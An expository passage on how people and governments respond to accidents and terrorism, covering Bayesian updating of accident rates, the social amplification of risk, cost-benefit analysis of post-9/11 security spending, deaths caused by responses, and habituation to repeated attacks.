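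The figure of 0.025 depends on the choice of starting distribution. Gamma(1, 100) and Gamma(0.1, 10) also have an average of 0.01, but after one event in ten years they give 0.018 and 0.055. Observers can't determine from the accident itself which distribution to use. The paper on robots therefore uses a set of starting distributions and reports a range. The satellite researchers instead estimated their starting distribution from the many other events in their data, but for the first incident of its kind there may be no other events to use.

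Assuming that the accident rate is constant is also a strong assumption. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, found that they had become less frequent over time, so an average over the whole period overstates the recent rate.

### What engineers could have learned from Three Mile Island

The same calculation helps explain how an engineer and a worried neighbor could have agreed about reactors in March 1979 and disagreed in April. Suppose both expected core damage once in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the industry had about 1,000 reactor-years behind it when the accident happened. If the neighbor's belief was Gamma(0.5, 5,000), correct arithmetic raises the estimate to one in 4,000 after the accident. If the engineer's was Gamma(100, 1,000,000), the same arithmetic hardly changes the estimate.

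People disagree about how much to trust the engineer's original estimate of the reactor's accident risk. Nobody had a million reactor-years of experience to check it against, so the engineer's confidence had to come from models of how pumps, valves and people fail. The accident was evidence about the accuracy of those models as well as the safety of the reactor.

Later experience gives the neighbor some support. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five cases of core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and either one or three at Fukushima, depending on whether its three damaged reactors are counted separately. At the predicted rate of one in 10,000 reactor-years, the paper puts the expected number at about one. Three accidents are not overwhelming evidence against that rate, because even if it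 were exactly right, the chance of three or more would be about 8 percent over 10,000 reactor-years and 19 percent over 15,000. Counting Fukushima as three makes the prediction look much worse, but a single tsunami caused all three, so they weren't independent.

The paper has stronger evidence on costs. It compares the losses that safety studies predict with those in a database of 99 nuclear events, and concludes that events costing more than $1 billion happen about a hundred times as often as the studies predict. Counting the cost of responses as damage would explain part of the gap, since safety studies concentrate on physical failures.

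Counting accidents also leaves out what investigators learn from the wreckage. The weakened glue in the plane in which Knute Rockne died gave them reason to suspect every Fokker with the same wing. Investigators can learn a great deal about the rest of a fleet from one crash if the other planes share the fault, but very little if the pilot was drunk.

### How a signal grows or shrinks

Most people learn about an accident from somebody else. In their 1988 framework, the social amplification of risk, Kasperson and colleagues call the scientists, public agencies, journalists, campaigners, friends and neighbors who pass on the news "amplification stations". Each selects and interprets information about the risk, then passes on a version that may be more or less alarming. People act on what they hear, and their actions cause further losses, which also become news.

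The framework lists four features of information that can enlarge a signal: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls up. The amount can matter even when the information is wrong, because repeated stories keep attention on one risk and revive memories of earlier failures. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports warned that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow the top off. Specialists then worked out that the vessel had too little oxygen for an explosion, but people around the world had already heard the warning.

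People can also take a message to mean something its sender did not intend. Kasperson and colleagues give the example of regulators who announce that a contaminant in the water poses a very low risk compared with other risks. Residents may conclude that the regulators do not care about them. Something similar happened in Goiânia, where advice that pregnant women should stay at home led many of them to go to the stadium.

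Agencies can play down one part of a risk and emphasize another before journalists hear about it. In 1984, the Environmental Protection Agency was dealing with ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about them. It knew that leaded gasoline also released significant amounts of the chemical into the air, but the public heard only about food and water.

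The wholesalers who profited from farmers' fears in Goiânia were an amplification station with a financial motive. The framework can include them, but an observer in September 1987 could not have used it to predict that the price would fall by half instead of a tenth.

### Can the framework predict anything?

The main criticism of the social amplification of risk framework is that it can fit any outcome, so no outcome can count against it. If an accident causes an uproar, a researcher can call it amplification, and if it causes none, attenuation. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that the framework would need new concepts to have predictive power. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, largely accept this. They call it a framework, not a theory, and defend it as a way to organize evidence and suggest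 hypotheses. They also describe a study of the American opioid crisis that found the framework useful for arranging the history but unable to show whether the response was appropriate.

Their defense is fair but limited. A checklist of who might enlarge a signal helps someone planning a press conference, but it is of little use to an insurer who has to price the next accident.

Researchers have had more success testing parts of the process. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, along chains of ten. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people favored points that fit their existing beliefs.

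Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, studied one link of such a chain. They gave 146 people articles about triclosan and asked them to write a message informing someone else. To induce stress, they first had about half of them speak and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Everyone rated their concern from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Concern rose by 23 points in the unstressed group but only 11 in the stressed group.

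The researchers describe the change with the equation C₁ − C₀ = w(s − C₀). C₀ and C₁ are a reader's concern before and after, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The signal, s, is the share of the text's positive and negative statements that are negative, and w is the fraction of the gap between C₀ and s that the reader closes. With s at 0.81, w was 0.43 for the unstressed readers, close to the 0.45 of the earlier experiment, and 0.23 for the stressed ones. However, people who merely felt more stressed tended to be more concerned and to write more alarming messages, so the study does not show that frightened people stay calm.

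The unstressed readers amplified the risk by one measure but not by another. Negative statements rose from 36 percent of the articles to 43 percent of the readers' messages. The readers had mainly left out neutral statements, and positive ones rose too, from 9 to 13 percent. Among non-neutral statements, the negative share fell slightly, from 80 percent in the articles to about 77 percent in the messages.

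Groups can also play down a real danger. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could tell their neighbors in a network that a situation was safe or dangerous, and false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false reassurance reached more people than true warnings in the first round of a disaster, but warnings reached more people in later rounds. Both results are evidence against the assumption that talk mostly spreads alarm.

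There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. As media coverage of possible dangers increased, people saw more risk and less benefit in the food. The perceived risk appeared to fall when the coverage did, but the perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year. The drop in perceived benefit might matter more to a seller, because customers who no longer fear a product may still see no reason to buy it.

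A more recent experiment, *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, tested how people respond to coverage of generative AI in health advice. Coverage that stressed risks made people see more risk than coverage that stressed benefits did, in every version of the test. That supports the first half of the framework, from information to perception. Most of the cost arises in the second half, from perception to lost sales and new rules, which a questionnaire completed after reading an article can't test.

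HSE's *Social amplification of risk* (2001), a British study, examined newspaper and television reporting from the first half of 1999 and how the public interpreted it. People combined the reports with personal experience and other sources, so the same story may affect people differently.

### The signal people see and the information an event carries

The word "amplification" seems to imply a correct original signal that somebody makes louder. The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected that this treats the experts' estimate as the true risk and everyone else's as a distortion. Kasperson and colleagues had denied in 1988 that a true risk exists. But if there is no true risk, it is unclear what a reaction has to exceed to count as amplified.

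The gamma calculation offers a better baseline. An event's information is how much the evidence justifies changing the risk estimate, given what people knew before, while its signal value is how much they actually change it. Experts can change their estimates by the wrong amount as easily as members of the public can.

Someone who ignores prior knowledge and looks only at the last ten years will estimate the new hazard's rate as zero before the accident and 0.1 a year afterward. The evidence supports a rate of 0.025, so the first estimate is too low and the second is four times as high as it should be. People seem to reason a little like this. Slovic and Weber report that people who learn the odds by making repeated choices tend to give rare events too little weight, because most of them have seen few or none. Slovic and Weber expect people to give rare events too much weight when one happens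 to occur early.

Health officials made the first of these errors in October 2001, when they took comfort from the lack of sick postal workers in Florida and New York. That was a very short record for a new hazard. In the example above, even ten quiet years lower the estimate for the new hazard only from 0.01 to 0.0083. The people who decided whether to close Brentwood gave the early anthrax cases too little weight as a warning, while people in Illinois were alarmed enough to hand in doughnut powder.

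How much people learn from an event also depends on what they already know. Specialists learned little about the danger from the Grand Canyon collision, but members of Congress learned a good deal. The accident therefore had a high signal value in Washington, and much of that was justified because people there had known so little.

Errors are easier to spot when people apply a signal to the wrong things. A contaminated Swiss cheese was weak evidence about cheese from French dairies, and cesium in a Goiânia junkyard was no evidence about farms outside the city. Kasperson and colleagues thought Three Mile Island may have made people worry about chemical plants or genetic engineering, and it is harder to say whether that worry was justified. If experts had promised that such an accident was nearly impossible, it gave people some reason to trust experts' promises less, even though a stuck reactor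 valve has no bearing on the risks of genetic engineering.

British researchers found this kind of reasoning when they asked members of the public about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Kasperson and colleagues reported in 2022 that participants kept bringing up fracking, a method of extracting gas, and complaining that "they told us it was safe". Fracking and carbon removal have little engineering in common, so the participants were carrying over a judgment about the people giving the assurances. That judgment deserves more weight if the same people, or others with the same incentives, are giving assurances again.

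Slovic and Weber conclude that it may be worth spending more to prevent accidents with a high signal value than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support. This is sound advice for a company like Johnson & Johnson, which loses sales whether or not its customers have read the evidence correctly. But when people take an accident as a much stronger warning than the evidence supports, a government can also publish a believable map of the contamination or let outsiders inspect the plant. These measures may reduce the cost of the next accident for less than it would cost to prevent it.

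## When a large response is an overreaction

Even someone who reads an accident's warning correctly can spend too much in answer to it. Critics who call a response excessive usually rely on three premises:

1. The response cost far more than the harm anyone could have expected it to prevent.
2. The same money would have saved more lives elsewhere.
3. Officials had cheaper ways to reassure people.

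The premise about reassurance is necessary to the argument because a response that prevents little harm may still be worth its cost if it calms a frightened public. Critics have made this argument most fully about American security spending after September 11, 2001. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, far more than the Goiânia accident or the anthrax letters, but the spending can be judged because the budgets are largely public and it has gone on long enough.

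### How many attacks would the spending have to prevent?

By 2010, the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the September 11 attacks, according to Mueller and Stewart (2014) in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. They calculated how many attacks the spending would have to prevent to be worthwhile.

Let *N* be the number of attacks that would succeed each year with no security measures, *L* the loss from each one, and *R* the share of the risk that the new spending removes. The spending breaks even when *N* × *L* × *R* equals its cost. Mueller and Stewart put the loss from the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people, at about $500 million, and assume that the new spending removes half the risk. At $75 billion a year, the spending breaks even when *N* is $75 billion / ($500 million × 0.5), or 300 attacks a year.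 It would have to prevent half of them, about three a week.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shooting at Fort Hood, Texas, 2009 | $100 million | 750 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 a year |
| September 11 attacks | $200 billion | one every 2.7 years |
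| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station, New York | $5 trillion | one every 67 years |

An earlier paper, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011), states that the measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each costing $100 million. This more alarming number circulates, but the new spending would have to stop only 750 attacks a year. If the spending removed 45 percent of the risk, the country would have to face 1,667 attacks a year for it to stop 750.

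Even 150 attacks a year is far more than the record suggests. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases in the 12 years after September 11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, and these killed 19 people. The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank where Mueller is a senior fellow, calculates that the spending would have to prevent some 4,800 deaths a year to justify its cost. This values each life at $15 million, about twice the usual figure at the time, to account for people's dread of terrorism. Terrorists have killed about a dozen people a year. Those deaths happened despite the spending, so they don't measure how many it prevented, but the gap is very large.

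The calculation also favors the spending. Mueller and Stewart attribute $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from September 11 to lives lost and $30 billion to physical damage. Most of the rest is lost output, much of it from canceled travel and interrupted business, which counts here as response cost. If the spending were credited only with preventing direct harm, it would have to stop three attacks of that size every two years to break even.

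But the result depends mostly on the largest attacks. Suppose the spending prevents one Boston-size attack a year, one London-size attack every five years and one September 11 every twenty. Preventing these would be worth $11.5 billion a year. Preventing one nuclear explosion at Grand Central every 79 years would cover the other $63.5 billion. Mueller thinks such a bomb very unlikely, and he may be right, but anyone who disagrees can accept the budget without believing that it prevents three bombings a week.

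### Probability neglect and availability cascades

Critics also explain why a democracy would overspend. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. This differs from the availability heuristic, in which people estimate probability poorly because they judge it by how easily examples come to mind. People who neglect probability hardly use an estimate at all.

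*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk. To avoid a $20 penalty, the median person would pay $1 if the chance was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, the median person would pay $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent.

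Zeckhauser and Sunstein asked Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question described the risk plainly, students would pay an average of $241 to remove a risk of one in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of one in a million. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $250 and $212. In another test, students said how much they would demand to accept an electric shock immediately after class. The median was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening.

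These experiments are good evidence that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability, but not that people ignore it. Each group at Harvard had between 12 and 23 students. In the shock test, students demanded an average of $1,283 for a certain shock and $661 for a 1 percent chance of one, but with groups that small, a real difference could easily go undetected. The researchers also predicted that a year's wait for the shock would make students more anxious and lead them to demand more, but they found no significant effect.

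Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how private fear can become public policy. People who know little about a hazard take other people's alarm as evidence and become alarmed themselves, while people who have doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, and so makes it seem more plausible. Activists, companies and officials who understand this process can start it deliberately.

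Kuran and Sunstein give the example of TWA Flight 800, which crashed off New York in 1996 and killed all 230 people aboard. They write that officials apparently did not believe terrorists were responsible but pretended in public to take the idea seriously. Within 45 days, a White House commission proposed extensive security measures. These cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, and apparently more than $6 billion once costs to consumers and producers were included. If a life is valued at $9.1 million, the measures would have had to prevent almost three such crashes every year to justify the total cost.

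In 2000, investigators concluded that Flight 800 had crashed because fuel vapor in a tank exploded, so the new security measures did not address the cause. But terrorists hijacked four airliners a year later, so the alarm concerned a real danger even though terrorism had not caused the crash. Kuran and Sunstein themselves say that cascades can do a lot of good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. A cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one, so the fact that one occurred does not prove that the response was too large.

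### What nobody could rule out in 2001

The best defense of a large early response is that officials could not yet rule out something much worse. Sunstein calls the response to the anthrax letters disproportionate, but he also writes that institutions "faced an unknown probability of a major health problem" and were right to respond. Zeckhauser and Sunstein admit that calling the precautions excessive could be hindsight bias, since there might have been a large anthrax conspiracy.

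When nobody can assign a probability, Sunstein thinks it reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule gives little help in practice because a response such as mass antibiotics also has a worst case. Sunstein himself objects to the precautionary principle on the grounds that acting against one risk usually creates others.

Rough probabilities are more useful, even when they are little better than guesses. In late 2001, American intelligence estimated that as many as 5,000 members of al-Qaeda were in the country. Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over many years. Suppose an official expected one attack on the scale of September 11 each year without security measures, but gave this belief only as much weight as one year of observation (Gamma(1, 1) in the notation used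 earlier for reactors). Spending that halved the risk would then have been worth $100 billion a year, well above its $75 billion cost.

After ten years without such an attack, the official's estimate falls to 1/11, or 0.09 a year, and the same spending is worth only $9 billion. But this calculation assumes that nobody was guarding against attacks during those years. Mueller and Stewart assume that old measures, new measures and public vigilance together removed 95 percent of the risk. If so, ten years with these protections provide only as much evidence as half a year without them. The estimate then falls only to 1/1.5, or 0.67 a year, and the spending is still worth $67 billion.

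Mueller and Stewart made that assumption to be fair to the security agencies. But the more effective they assume the measures were, the less they can infer about the threat from the quiet decade, so they need direct evidence that few capable terrorists existed.

They have a good deal of it. There were few plots in the months after the attacks, before most of the new measures were in place. In 2005, the FBI and other agencies reported that they had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. Some suspected terrorists went to prison briefly on minor charges, and none of those released appears among the 54 cases. Insurers offer a further clue. In 2009 the median annual premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a chance of destruction below one in 30,000 a year. (The government had promised to share insurers' losses, so the premium may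 have been too low.)

All this is fairly strong evidence that the threat was much smaller than officials feared. But it accumulated over several years, so it is a much stronger argument against keeping the budget than against the first emergency measures.

### Could the money have saved more lives elsewhere?

Some safety rules save lives far more cheaply than others. Kuran and Sunstein report that American regulations on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while some rules on cancer-causing chemicals cost well over $10 million. They also cite an estimate, from a 1994 doctoral dissertation, that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year by moving existing spending to better uses. They acknowledge that other scholars doubt the data on what regulations cost.

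This argument has practical limits. Once every car has a safe steering column, buying more columns cannot save another life for $100,000. Congress funded security because voters were afraid of terrorism, and money cut from that budget would not automatically have gone to road safety. A fair comparison has to use something officials could really have bought instead.

Aviation security offers an example. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller examine a plan that combines three ways to prevent another attack like those of September 11. It would cut the budget for armed air marshals by 75 percent to $300 million a year, double the budget for arming pilots to $44 million, and spend $13.5 million a year on extra barriers outside cockpit doors, saving about $865 million a year overall. If the barriers and pilots protect planes as well as the marshals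 did, an airline passenger who cares only about hijackings could support the changes, because they don't require moving money from preventing terrorism to fighting cancer.

Critics often compare terrorism with everyday dangers. Over the past half century, an American's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack at home was about one in 4 million, according to a paper from the Cato Institute. The chance of drowning in a bathtub is about one in 950,000, and of dying in a car crash about one in 8,200. Mueller and Stewart list the objections to such comparisons, including that terrorism damages trust within a society and that bathtubs are useful. More importantly, deaths from terrorism, unlike bathtub drownings, can rise a hundredfold in one morning. A long average therefore predicts next year's drownings well but next year's terrorism deaths poorly. The comparison can still help a traveler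 decide whether to worry.

### Can a government buy calm?

Only weak evidence suggests that officials could have reassured people more cheaply. Sunstein recommends trying information and education first, but he knows of no strategy that reliably reduces fear. At Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, the health department publicized studies that found little evidence of harm, but residents were no less worried. Talking about a tiny risk can increase concern even when most of what people hear is reassuring, because it helps them picture the disaster.

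In one experiment, people who were angry about a risk from nuclear waste saw it as much more threatening than an identical risk from natural radon gas. The anger had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in the risk itself. Comparing the risk with normal levels reduced the effect only to about 2,000-fold. Sunstein suggests changing the subject and letting time pass. That costs almost nothing, but it would have been hard while thousands of people were waiting outside a stadium in Goiânia.

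Defenders of large responses can also count the relief of fear as a benefit. A person who is terrified of flying suffers on every flight, even if the plane is perfectly safe. Sunstein accepts that baseless fear is a real harm, and that a government should relieve it if information fails and a cheap measure would work. *The economics of terrorism* (Llussá and Tavares, 2007) surveys research suggesting that the harm people suffer from fear of terrorism far exceeds their expected losses, while the direct effect of attacks on economic output is mostly small and brief. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare some security measures to police horses at night, which may catch fewer criminals than a patrol car but reassure residents who hear the hooves from bed.

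The $75 billion came to about $240 a year for every American in 2010. In polls, roughly 40 percent said they worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. If the spending had ended all of that worry and done nothing else, it would have cost about $600 a year for each worried person. Some people might gladly pay that much to stop worrying.

There is little sign that the spending made people less afraid. The Cato Institute's paper reports that the share of people worried about terrorism fell from 58 percent just after the September 11 attacks to about 40 percent by the end of 2001, before most of the new money was spent. It then stayed near 40 percent for a decade and a half, while the country spent more than $1 trillion. People might have been more afraid without the spending, and a poll can't rule that out. Still, anyone who defends such a budget as a way to reduce fear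 should be able to point to some improvement.

Visible action may also preserve trust in the authorities, but it can alarm people. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that police officers posted at the doors of college buildings remind students of shootings. In Goiânia, people went to the stadium partly because officials had cordoned off areas without explaining why.

Mueller and Stewart doubt another defense, that a forceful response deters imitators. Plotters who wanted to attack the American military have typically chosen recruiting offices in cities rather than guarded bases, so security at the bases may have only moved the danger elsewhere. Llussá and Tavares also report that terrorists switch between targets and methods. A huge response may even encourage attacks. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, notes that terrorists seem to understand how easily they can cause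 fear out of proportion to the harm they do. Deterrence is a better argument for hunting the sender of the anthrax letters than for testing doughnut powder in Illinois. After an accident like Goiânia, a forceful response could deter only careless owners of radioactive equipment.

### Responses that killed people

After September 11, many Americans drove instead of flying, and driving is much more dangerous. In 2004, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated that about 350 extra people died, more than were aboard the four hijacked planes. In a later paper, he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over twelve months.

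The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon used a statistical model that adjusted for trends, weather and other influences on road deaths. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure, and as many as 2,300 in all.

The higher estimate is hard to explain by extra driving alone. Americans drove about 2.8 trillion miles in 2001, and about 42,000 people died on the roads. At that rate, 981 extra deaths in three months would require about 65 billion extra miles, 9 percent more than in a normal quarter. Gigerenzer's estimate of 350 deaths would require only about 3 percent more.

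Some of the extra deaths may have happened because stress made people drive worse, rather than because they drove more, as Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009. They found no unusual rise in driving across the country, but they found more road deaths in the Northeast, close to the attacks. A later study by Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that driving had increased most in states near New York and in states with more highways and cars. Both explanations could be partly right. Either way, these deaths count as harm from the response, but better information about the safety of flying would have prevented only those caused by extra driving.

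Airport security can have the same effect for much longer. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and added costs at airports lead to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because passengers on short trips choose to drive instead. If this is right, the checks have to prevent more than two crashes as deadly as Flight 800 each year to offset those deaths.

The evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a starker case. After a tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems in March 2011, about 150,000 people left their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Local authorities have certified more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture as related to the disaster but not directly caused by the earthquake or tsunami.

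That total counts deaths for which families applied for condolence money and a local panel decided that the disaster had contributed. It is therefore not the number of people the evacuation killed. It includes people who lost their homes to the tsunami, and some of the dead were old and ill enough that they might not have lived much longer. It leaves out people whose families never applied.

Studies of nursing homes give better evidence that evacuation caused deaths. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues followed residents of five homes that evacuated from the city of Minamisoma. Their death rate was about 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The rate varied widely among the homes, and the researchers thought that planning and care during the move explained much of the variation. Evacuation may also have prevented some cancers by reducing exposure to radiation, but that benefit was smallest for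 frail nursing home residents, who were also most at risk from a long bus ride.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that the reaction to Three Mile Island also killed people, because utilities burned coal and oil instead of building new reactors. The pollution from those fuels was certainly harmful, but American utilities had been canceling reactors since the mid-1970s, so the accident can't account for all of it.

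### Judging a response by what was known on the day

Whether a large response was an overreaction depends on whether it was likely to be worth its cost, given the evidence officials had at the time or could easily have obtained, and whether they cut it back as better evidence arrived.

In the first days of the Fukushima accident, officials did not know how much more radiation the reactors would release, so it made sense to tell healthy people nearby to leave. But moving nursing-home residents without a plan for their care was a mistake even then, because doctors already knew that such moves were dangerous.

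American security spending after September 11 probably passes the first part of the test and fails the second. A guess of one attack on that scale a year was pessimistic in 2001 but not foolish. By 2010, officials had years of evidence that the threat was smaller, and the extra $75 billion was still in the budget. The security measures after Flight 800 fail the first part if Kuran and Sunstein are right about what officials privately believed.

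The words "could cheaply have obtained" matter because, without them, officials could excuse almost any response by staying ignorant. Congress's audit office asked the Department of Homeland Security to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that a study would be useful but replied that it "would place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart think a few analysts could have done the work in a year or less.

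The same test can also identify responses that are too small. A 60-day supply of antibiotics for the workers at Brentwood would have been worth its cost given what officials knew in mid-October 2001, and the treatment would have been easy to stop.

### Why measures stay

Officials have a personal reason to keep a measure that no longer makes sense. Suppose a checkpoint costs $100 million a year and each year has one chance in 10,000 of stopping an attack that would do $5 billion of damage, which makes it worth an average of $500,000 a year. An official who closes it saves the public a net $99.5 million a year and will probably get no thanks. If an attack follows, the official may lose their career, even if the checkpoint would not have stopped the attacker.

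Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect officials to do too much whenever they can claim credit for acting or face blame for doing nothing. In their example, from 2001, the new Bush administration suspended a proposal to tighten the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. After a public outcry it adopted the stricter limit, although one estimate put the yearly cost per household at 86 cents in the largest water districts and $163 in some of the smallest.

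Fear of blame also discourages people outside government from voicing doubts. Kuran and Sunstein point out that someone who comes to doubt an established danger gains little by saying so, because speaking up alone will not change the policy and can make them unpopular. Most doubters therefore stay silent, and younger people grow up hearing only that the danger is serious. In an informal survey two decades after Love Canal, law students at the University of Chicago still ranked abandoned waste sites high on a list of risks, though few experts would have agreed.

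Some agencies also use methods that make unnecessary measures hard to detect. Mueller and Stewart describe a scoring system that the Department of Homeland Security frequently used to decide which sites to protect. It gave up to 80 points for a site's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, and added the two. A vulnerable and important site could score 80 even if there was no chance of an attack. If the department had multiplied likelihood by consequences, as risk analysts normally do, the site would have scored zero.

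Mueller and Stewart think politicians exaggerate the danger of doing less, since voters have often accepted a restrained response to terrorism. According to the Cato Institute's paper, if no policy reduces the public's fear, officials might as well spend the money where it saves the most lives. This is reasonable advice, but an official who followed it would still have to explain the next attack.

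Some measures are worth keeping, such as hardened cockpit doors, which are cheap and which Mueller and Stewart judge cost-effective. Others last for years because nobody has to justify them again. In December 2001, a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives in his shoes, and other passengers and the crew stopped him. American airports required nearly all travelers to take off their shoes at security from 2006 until the government dropped the rule in July 2025.

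## Whether responses weaken when an incident recurs

The rule that air travelers remove their shoes at security lasted nearly two decades, probably much longer than most travelers' fear of shoe bombs. At least three parts of a response can change at different speeds: how frightened people are and how many ask for checks, how long customers stay away, and what governments do. A second incident could frighten people less than the first and still lead to stricter rules.

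When a similar event recurs, people may react less strongly each time (habituation) or more strongly (sensitization). They may also learn what to do. Doctors who have treated nerve-gas victims may put just as much effort into responding to the next attack but recognize the poison sooner.

Habituation means reacting less to each new event, and it is easy to confuse with recovering after a single one. If people calm down within two months of every attack, but each new attack alarms them as much as the last, they haven't habituated. A test of habituation needs at least two similar events, and real events usually differ in many ways besides their order.

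### The arithmetic of a second accident

In the earlier example, one accident in ten years raised the estimated rate for the new hazard from 0.01 to 0.025 a year. If another accident happens in the following ten years, the distribution changes from Gamma(1.5, 60) to Gamma(2.5, 70), and the estimate rises to 2.5/70, or about 0.036 a year.

The second accident is less surprising than the first. If the accident rate has a Gamma(α, β) distribution, the chance of no accident in the next *T* years is (β/(β + T))^α, which gives the last row of this table.

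| | Before any accident | After one | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated accidents per year | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| Chance of at least one in the next ten years | 9 percent | 21 percent | 28 percent |

The first accident raises the estimate by 0.015 and the second raises it by 0.011. If each accident does $1 billion of damage, as before, the second could justify up to about $10.7 million a year of extra prevention on top of the $15 million for the first. So it can be reasonable to be less alarmed by the second accident and to add fewer new measures after it. Removing the old measures would be harder to defend, because the hazard now looks more dangerous than it did after the first accident.

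The new estimate also depends on the time between accidents. If the second accident comes 40 years after the first estimate of 0.025, the new estimate is 2.5/100, which is still 0.025. It would be higher if the accident came sooner and lower if it came later.

Sensitization can also be reasonable. Suppose that after the first accident, regulators said new rules had cut the risk by 90 percent. Anyone who believed them would have put the chance of another accident within ten years at 2.4 percent. A second accident would then be more surprising than the first and would give people good reason to doubt that the rules had worked.

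*Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, distinguishes two ways people become less vigilant. In "adaptive habituation", they learn more about a threat and protect themselves more precisely. In "erosive habituation", they relax because a long time has passed without visible harm. Erosive habituation is dangerous for someone whose phone contains incriminating traces, since nothing may happen until an official inspects it. A decade without an incident can mislead people about a new hazard in the same way.

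### Fear after the first attack and the third

*Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, by Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard, allows a rough comparison of responses to three deadly attacks in Britain: the London bombings of 2005, which killed 52 people; the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007; and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. The paper uses monthly internet surveys of about 1,300 people each to compare people interviewed in the 30 days before each attack with others interviewed afterward.

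Across the three attacks, the share of people who thought the risk of terrorism had worsened rose from about 52 percent to more than 75 percent in the first few days. The first-week increase was similar each time. It lasted for the four months researchers tracked after the London bombings, but mostly disappeared within a month after the two later attacks.

The recovery may have been faster because people had become habituated, or because the later attacks were much smaller and received less coverage. In the first week, the murder of one man in 2013 alarmed people about as much as the 52 deaths in 2005 had, which is evidence against habituation. Three foiled plots against airliners also raised the perceived risk, but the first-week increase was about 40 percent smaller than after the deadly attacks.

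Pickard, Bove and Efthyvoulou (2026), in *Beyond the headlines*, linked household surveys to 97 British attacks that killed or injured someone between 1992 and 2020. Their analysis of life satisfaction covers 67 of these attacks and more than 53,000 people. An attack within 100 kilometers of a person's home in the previous 30 days lowered their life satisfaction by about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. Attacks from earlier in the year had no clear effect. Recent attacks increased mental distress only among people who were already distressed when they joined the survey.

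The researchers convert the loss of life satisfaction into about £81 per person for each nearby attack. Inner London averaged 1.72 such attacks a year, so they put the yearly loss there at nearly £400 million. This estimate assumes every attack is equally upsetting. The researchers show that most people recover quickly, but they don't test whether a tenth attack upsets people less than the first.

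The political scientists Micha Germann, Amélie Godefroidt and Fernando Mendez tested habituation, which they call desensitization, more directly. They collected 837 estimates of how Islamist terrorism had affected political attitudes in Western democracies, from studies conducted between 2001 and 2019. The attitudes included support for tougher security, hostility toward immigrants and other outgroups, and national identification. The average effect was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations.

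The reported effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, but the decline was only 0.003 a year and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the country, the number of deaths and the design of each study. Habituation could explain the unadjusted decline, but so could the change in which countries were studied. American studies tend to find larger effects, and they made up 63 percent of the studies before 2005 but 22 percent of the later ones. Many of the early ones were about September 11. The number of earlier attacks also had little or no relation to the size of the effect.

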